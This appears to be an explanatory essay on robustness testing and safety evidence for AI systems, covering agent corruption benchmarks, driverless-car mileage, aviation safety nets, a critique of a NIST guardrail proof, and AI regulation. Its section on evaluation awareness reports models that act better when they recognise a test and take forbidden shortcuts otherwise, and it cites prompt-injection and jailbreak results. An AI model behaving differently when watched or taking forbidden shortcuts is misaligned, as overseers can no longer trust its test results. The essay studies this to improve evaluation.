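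They conclude that modern models are more robust to template changes than researchers had believed. This is good evidence about questions with a definite answer, but it does not rule out real sensitivity in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine a creature on another planet and scored how novel its structure was. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six wordings of the request, which used verbs such as "imagine" and "picture". Each average covers only ten answers, so some of the difference may be chance.

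Whether such a shift matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a new wording raised every model's score by two points, the ranking would stay the same, but a fixed pass mark would become easier to reach. *AlienBench* therefore measures the agreement between rankings separately from the average change in score. A tester can also report the worst score across several wordings instead of the average, but testing six wordings does not replace testing against an attacker who searches for a damaging one.

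### AgentHijack

For agents, ordinary trouble extends beyond the wording of the request. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, created the nearest equivalent to ImageNet-C. They took 369 computer tasks from an existing benchmark, OSWorld, and combined each with nine corruptions, for a total of 3,321 tasks:

- Changes to the screen: pop-ups, a different resolution, stray marks, subtitles and overlapping windows.
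- Unexpected events: an accidental click and a minimized application.
- Faults in the starting conditions: no network connection and a demand for login verification.

They tested nine models, including three versions of UI-TARS, a model trained to operate computers. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed. The published averages include the clean score, so the column for all nine corruptions shows an average recalculated without it. The last column divides that average by the clean score.

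| Agent | Clean | Pop-ups | New resolution | Login check | All nine corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21 | 10.28 | 11.69 | 10.48 | 18.13 | 75% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38 | 15.51 | 14.32 | 9.42 | 16.36 | 73% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20 | 13.09 | 10.03 | 8.31 | 12.80 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99 | 1.86 | 6.38 | 6.63 | 7.08 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 5.20 | 6.98 | 7.81 | 5.56 | 69% |
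| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 1.44 | 4.82 | 3.25 | 3.51 | 65% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24 | 0.86 | 3.68 | 3.12 | 2.92 | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23 | 1.41 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.26 | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97 | 0.77 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.37 | 35% |

Pop-ups cut the best agent's success rate by more than half, while stray marks lowered it by less than a point. The agent often clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was fully visible. After an accidental click, agents tended to treat the result as something they had done or to focus on whatever menu had opened. Without a network connection, they kept trying actions that could not work.

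*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends ratios like those in the last column. They have the same weakness as relative mCE for image classifiers. UI-TARS-7B-DPO keeps the largest share of its success, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes more tasks under corruption. The ratios for the weakest agents are also imprecise because those agents completed few clean tasks (about 16 of 369 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). These models are old and far less capable than current agents, so the table is weak evidence of how often an agent released in late 2026 would fail.

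Some of the corruptions also change what the agent should do. If a computer requires a password the agent doesn't have, it may be sensible to stop and ask for it. The benchmark checks whether the task was completed, so an agent that stops for a good reason may score no better than one that clicks around aimlessly.

Sun and colleagues also built an improved agent from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with a second model that checks the starting conditions and summarizes changes on the screen. Average success under corruption rose to 22.34%, and success on clean tasks rose to 27.80%. The gain was only slightly larger under corruption, although the agent improved a lot on pop-ups and login checks. Its training included 128 tasks from AgentHijack, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would handle corruptions it has not seen.

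AgentHijack contrasts corruption robustness with "adversarial robustness", but uses the second term unusually, to mean how an agent responds to high-risk tasks, such as those involving illegal acts or leaks of private data. This measures willingness to do harm and does not involve searching for the worst change to an ordinary task. An incapable agent could appear safe on this measure because it fails at everything.

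GPT-4o's results allow a rough comparison between hostile and ordinary changes. Talluri cites AgentDojo, a benchmark on which GPT-4o completed 69% of its users' tasks in normal conditions and 45% under prompt injection. It therefore kept about 65% of its normal success rate, the same share as in AgentHijack. The match is probably a coincidence, because the tasks differ and GPT-4o completed only about 20 of AgentHijack's clean ones. AgentDojo's figure also counts unfinished work, which is a different harm from obeying the attacker. A better experiment would give the same agents the same tasks with two kinds of pop-up, one harmless and one containing an attacker's instruction, and record unfinished tasks and harmful actions.

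### Models that recognize a test

A language model can sometimes infer from an artificial scenario that somebody is testing it, and then act differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. An image classifier, by contrast, gives the same answer to the same picture in a laboratory and on the road.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The commentator cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic's own investigations found them to be the most situationally aware of its recent models, and that the company acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety.

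A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test, since a model that labeled every interaction a test would score 100%.

Anthropic also looks for awareness in a model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness appears connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, these figures do not show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

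A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model its task is part of a benchmark can greatly change its behaviour. The task was designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line about the benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw, so its good behaviour in obvious traps did not extend to every task.

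Suppose a model recognizes a share r of tests, misbehaves at rate a when it recognizes one, and misbehaves at rate b when it does not. The measured rate is

r · a + (1 − r) · b

If a model misbehaves in 7% of the tests it recognizes as tests and 34% of those it doesn't, and it recognizes half of them, its measured misbehavior rate is 20.5%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 80% of its tests, the measured rate falls to 12.4%. Yet both models would misbehave 34% of the time in real use if they never suspected they were being tested. Running more test cases would narrow the error bars around 12.4% but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 34%.

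Awareness does not bias the measurement if a and b are equal. Anthropic aims for this in its guidelines for Claude, under which the model may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences were real. Awareness can also make behaviour worse in tests, since a model that believes nothing is at stake might take risks it would avoid in real use. But the evidence so far points mainly towards better behaviour in recognized tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

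Evaluators can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness and running the same scenario again. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research (2026), an organization that tests AI models for deception, argues that without such access governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to make or verify rigorous claims about loss of control. Even a developer with full access can fail to detect test awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

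## From a good score to a claim that a system is safe to deploy

A developer who offers a robustness score as evidence that a system is safe relies on at least six premises:

1. The score measures the harm that matters.
2. The test conditions match the operational profile.
3. The test had enough trials for the failure rate the developer wants to rule out.
4. The developer releases the same system that it tested.
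5. Nobody trained or tuned the system to do well on the test.
6. Conditions and attackers will not change after release.

If one of these premises is false, the score can still be accurate, but it is weaker evidence of safety. In practice, none of them is exactly true, so a buyer needs to know how far each one is from the truth and whether that difference makes the system look safer than it is.

### Which errors cause harm

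Accuracy counts every error equally. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is dangerous and the opposite mistake is mainly a nuisance. Suppose that in 1,000 pictures, one classifier mistakes ten green lights for red and another mistakes five red lights for green. The second classifier is more accurate, but any of its errors could cause a crash.

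A developer can address this by reporting the dangerous errors separately, but the harm an error does depends on where it happens. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot spilling water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. The maker of a general-purpose classifier therefore cannot decide for every buyer which errors are dangerous.

Some harm also comes from parts of a system that a robustness test does not examine. The newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of the most serious recent crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis. The one most clearly the company's fault was arguably a crash in which a wheel came off, which no score for the driving software would have predicted.

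### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

Reliability assessment estimates how often a system will fail in use. Zhao and colleagues divide all possible inputs into small regions and calculate the probability that a classifier will mislabel the next input it receives:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the share of inputs encountered in use that fall in region i, taken from the operational profile, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that region.

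The formula also works for large regions. In this invented example there are only two, clear weather and fog. Half of the benchmark's pictures are foggy, but only 5% of the pictures taken on the buyer's road are.

| Model | Errors in clear weather | Errors in fog | Errors on the benchmark | Errors on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2.2% |
| B | 0.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |

Model A has a better benchmark score than Model B but makes more than twice as many errors on the road, so it is less safe if all errors do equal harm. But if an error in fog does ten times as much harm as one in clear weather, A is safer, because it does 4.9 units of harm per 100 pictures and B does 5.7.

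Developers seldom know the operational profile exactly before release, but a rough estimate may be enough. If all errors are equally harmful, B is safer than A as long as fog makes up less than 25% of pictures, and a buyer could probably establish that from weather records. If errors in fog are ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 3%, and the buyer needs much better information.

Zhao and colleagues use far smaller regions, each meant to contain inputs with only one correct label. Their method has four steps:

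1. Divide the input space into cells narrower than the smallest gap between examples of different classes.
2. Estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of existing data.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the errors. If a cell contains examples with different labels, assume that the classifier always fails there.
4. Add up the weighted error rates, with a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates.

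The second step assumes that the existing data are a random sample of future inputs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of examples from each class. The third step is weak in cells with no data, where the method takes the classifier's own most common answer as the correct label. A classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore appears to be right.

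The number of cells is a more basic obstacle. The main example has two input values and 62,500 cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so splitting each value's range into just two parts would give about 10⁹²⁵ cells. For photographs, testers can realistically apply the formula only to broad conditions such as fog or night, and a single average for each condition may hide large differences within it.

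Driverless cars show how much the place of use can matter. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The overall figure would be a poor forecast for San Francisco or Austin.

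### Composite scores

A reliability assessment takes its weights from the conditions in which a system will operate. A composite robustness score also adds up weighted results, but someone usually chooses the weights, and that choice can determine which model ranks first.

Two ResNet-18 networks from PRBench illustrate this. The ordinary network has 94.85% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one trained with PGD has 83.83% clean accuracy and 46.34% under AutoAttack. The table combines the two scores with different weights.

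| Weight on accuracy under attack | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 50% | 47.4 | 65.1 |

The ordinary network ranks first if accuracy under attack gets less than about 19% of the total weight. With equal weights, accuracy under attack decides the ranking, because it differs by 46 points between these networks while clean accuracy differs by 11.

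A composite score gives a buyer, who has to choose one model, a way to combine the evidence. But an average lets a good result make up for a disastrous one. If the score on attacked pictures has a 10% weight, a network that fails on all of them can still score 85 overall. A buyer who expects attackers could instead set a minimum for each score and compare only the models that meet all of them. *Science of Safe AI* points out that safety can't always be expressed as a single number, because its goals can conflict or be impossible to compare.

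### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organization RAND, applied the zero-failure rule (about 3/p failure-free trials to show that a failure rate is below p) to driverless cars, counting each mile as a trial. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To show that their death rate is half the human rate, driverless cars would need about 550 million miles without a death.

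Measuring the death rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate within 20% of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before a car is released, that its death rate is low enough.

One way around the problem is to count more common events. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that driverless cars have no higher an injury rate. But inferring a low death rate from a low injury rate assumes that the ratio of deaths to injuries is similar for driverless cars and human drivers. It might not be, because a driverless car could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal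 crashes.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. It had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance on comparable streets. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo reports a reduction of 82%, close to the 81% that IIHS found independently with older data.

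This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have caused much less serious harm than human drivers would have. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because Waymo's main comparison combines them with serious injuries and the 2013 national rate implies only about three deaths over that distance. The national rate also includes motorways, which Waymo's human benchmark excludes.

The measure and the benchmark can also change which city looks safest. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%), the reverse of the IIHS results. IIHS counted all crashes that people would typically report to the police, not just those with injuries. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which may explain some of the difference.

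Waymo gathered these miles after opening its service to the public, so they could not have justified the original release. The company calls them a retrospective check and decides whether a system is ready using a safety case, a structured argument supported by several kinds of evidence. Past miles also cannot rule out a fault shared across the fleet. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, and *Science of Safe AI* notes that a fleet with a shared fault can do far more harm than one bad driver.

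### Testing every input

If a system has few possible inputs, a developer can avoid the sampling problem by testing all of them. Aviation researchers have tried this for collision avoidance, where a wrong instruction could send a pilot towards another aircraft.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe what EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. A developer should show that the learned component is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, the range of conditions for which it is designed, including rare combinations. Three objectives are especially relevant:

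- LM-04 asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the component may do on new data than on its training data.
- LM-10 asks the developer to verify the trained model against its requirements.
- IMP-11 asks for the same check on the version that will run on the aircraft.

EASA acknowledges that the usual statistical limits for objective LM-04 are too loose to be useful for large networks. A proposed new version of the guidance splits the objective into a limit set in advance and a check after training.

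Christensen and colleagues meet these objectives with a "safety net". They start from a table that gives the correct instruction for every point on a grid of flight situations, with inputs such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. They then proceed as follows:

1. Train small networks to reproduce the table.
2. Run the networks on every grid point.
3. Store each point where a network is wrong, together with the correct instruction, in a second table.
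4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point, check the second table first, and use the network if the point is not there.

The combined system is correct at every grid point because the second table replaces all the network's errors. A better network only makes that table smaller. The networks are right on 99.65% of the horizontal system's roughly 2.2 million points and 97.77% of the vertical system's roughly 36.5 million.

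"Correct" means that the system agrees with the original table, so any mistake in that table remains. The guarantee also covers only the grid points, and real aircraft fly between them. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the other aircraft's direction, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. Rounding can then be off by up to 4.5 degrees, which is a position error of about 3,900 feet for an aircraft 50,000 feet away. Christensen and colleagues leave guarantees between grid points to later work, although an earlier version of the method verified whole regions.

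Saving memory is supposed to be the method's main advantage, but a plain list with one byte for each grid point would take up less memory than the safety nets. The list would need only about 2 mebibytes for the horizontal system and 35 for the vertical one, while the systems take up 4.8 and 223. A table for a fuller version of the collision-avoidance system takes up at least 4,096 mebibytes, but comparing the two systems with it overstates the savings because they are much simpler. Christensen and colleagues expect a more efficient format to shrink the vertical system to about 20 mebibytes.

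The method might save more memory on the full systems, but those have far more points. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion for each part of the full horizontal system, compared with 53,792 in the system they studied. Adding two inputs with 20 values each multiplies the number of points by 400. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images at CIFAR-10's small size, and no table of correct answers for them. Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for a few instrument readings but not for camera images.

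### Tuning to the test and changing the system

In their work on safety nets, Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same grid points. Overfitting does no harm there because the system rounds every input to one of those points. Most tests, however, cover only a sample of future inputs, so a network can learn the sample without learning the task. Patch Gaussian, for example, kept only an eighth of its gain when researchers replaced the corruptions in ImageNet-C with dissimilar ones.

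Training on simulated fog is sensible for a car that will drive in fog, but a test with the same simulated fog then becomes weak evidence about how the car will handle real fog. The developer can fix this by keeping some of the test conditions out of training, preferably with an outside tester who does not reveal them.

The system tested may also differ from the one sold. Kalra and Paddock describe test drives in which a trained operator takes over before a likely failure, so the failure count depends on engineers' reconstruction of what the car would have done alone. IIHS avoided this problem by calculating Waymo's crash rate from driverless trips only, which excluded 25 of 89 crashes. Even a different order of arithmetic can change a network's answers, and a language model may behave better when it detects a test.

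Software updates make this harder. If every new version reset the count of failure-free miles, no car maker could finish the 275 million. Waymo's total spans several years, during which its software and service area changed. A developer can reasonably give old miles some weight if it repeats a fixed set of tests on each new version and investigates any result that gets worse. But one small change can introduce a serious fault, so old miles should count for less after a major update.

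### The NIST proof and monitoring after release

Even an unchanged system can become less safe if it moves to a new city or if attackers learn more. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, limits its results to the vehicles it studied. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that, according to the announcement, shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

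Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. He assumes that prompts can have any length. From this he argues that a policy blocks infinitely many of them, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy also blocks. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument concerns statements of this form, where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number:

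"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

This means, roughly, that nobody can compress x to n bits or fewer. A million repetitions of the letter "a" can be compressed a great deal, while a million random letters cannot. The proof then runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
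2. Suppose that the checker could accept a proof of the statement for at least one blocked prompt. A short program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts.
3. The length of this search program hardly depends on n, because writing down the number n takes only about log₂ n bits. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
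4. A program shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that supposedly no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept a proof of the statement.

The result is that some true statements about how far blocked prompts can be compressed have no proof that the checker can accept. Vassilev concludes that every policy will let some adversarial prompts through, but this does not follow. A filter can block a prompt without knowing how far it can be compressed, and the proof concerns prompts that the policy already blocks. A policy that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it is a counterexample because it satisfies all the assumptions and no prompt could get past it.

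A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. In one part of its proof, the statement about compression is false for every blocked prompt. The checker is right to reject a false statement, so its rejection isn't evidence of a weak guardrail either.

Vassilev's discussion of ambiguity offers a better argument for the same conclusion. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A filter that has only the words as input must treat all three alike, so it will either refuse some legitimate users or help some attackers. This argument applies only to systems meant to be useful, and it rests on examples rather than a proof.

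Experience also suggests that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is unrealistic. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, the commentator Ben Goertzel writes that the US government told Anthropic it could reopen access to its Fable model if it made jailbreaks impossible, and that Anthropic replied that no such guarantee exists.

NIST recommends having teams keep looking for new attacks, regularly updating systems to block the attacks they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have. This is good advice whether or not the proof supports it, because stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered the scores of image classifiers that had looked robust, and a better-trained version of the Shade attacker reversed the ranking of two Claude models.

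Monitoring also has limits. *Science of Safe AI* points out that a running system usually has no correct answers to compare its outputs with. Crashes are easier to notice than wrong labels, but IIHS considers current US crash data too poor for continuous monitoring of a much larger driverless fleet. Its researchers had to sort through 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so they could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

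Monitoring works best when the first failures do little harm, so that the developer can learn from them. After users complain that a chatbot sometimes gives rude answers, its developer can correct it. But if a single jailbreak could help someone build a biological weapon, finding it after release may be too late, so the evidence of safety before release has to be much stronger.

### What standards, laws and developers require

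The ISO/IEC 24029 international standards cover how to assess the robustness of neural networks. The first part, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods such as those in certified robustness. Neither part sets a score at which a system counts as safe to use.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It covers ordinary faults and attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article sets no minimum figures. Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific tests.

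The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. A supplier should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its product.

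Developers of the most capable AI models also publish their own safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such a framework should pair each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold. If measured risk reaches the first, the safeguards must meet the second, or the company should pause development or release. Robustness evidence mainly helps show whether the safeguards meet their threshold. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give novices substantial help with a biological weapon, expert attackers must fail to get that help in 1,000 hours of trying.

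Such a promise means little unless the company says how much risk it will accept and why 1,000 hours is enough. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

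These totals depend on how the criteria are weighted. They also measure what companies promise in the documents, not what they do, and one of the study's contributors helped write the proposal that the criteria come from. Still, the low scores on risk tolerance are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use robustness evidence. If a company has not said how much risk is acceptable, an outsider cannot tell whether a 1% attack success rate is good enough for release.

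These promises are starting to have legal force. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Vague thresholds in a framework also make violations harder to prove.
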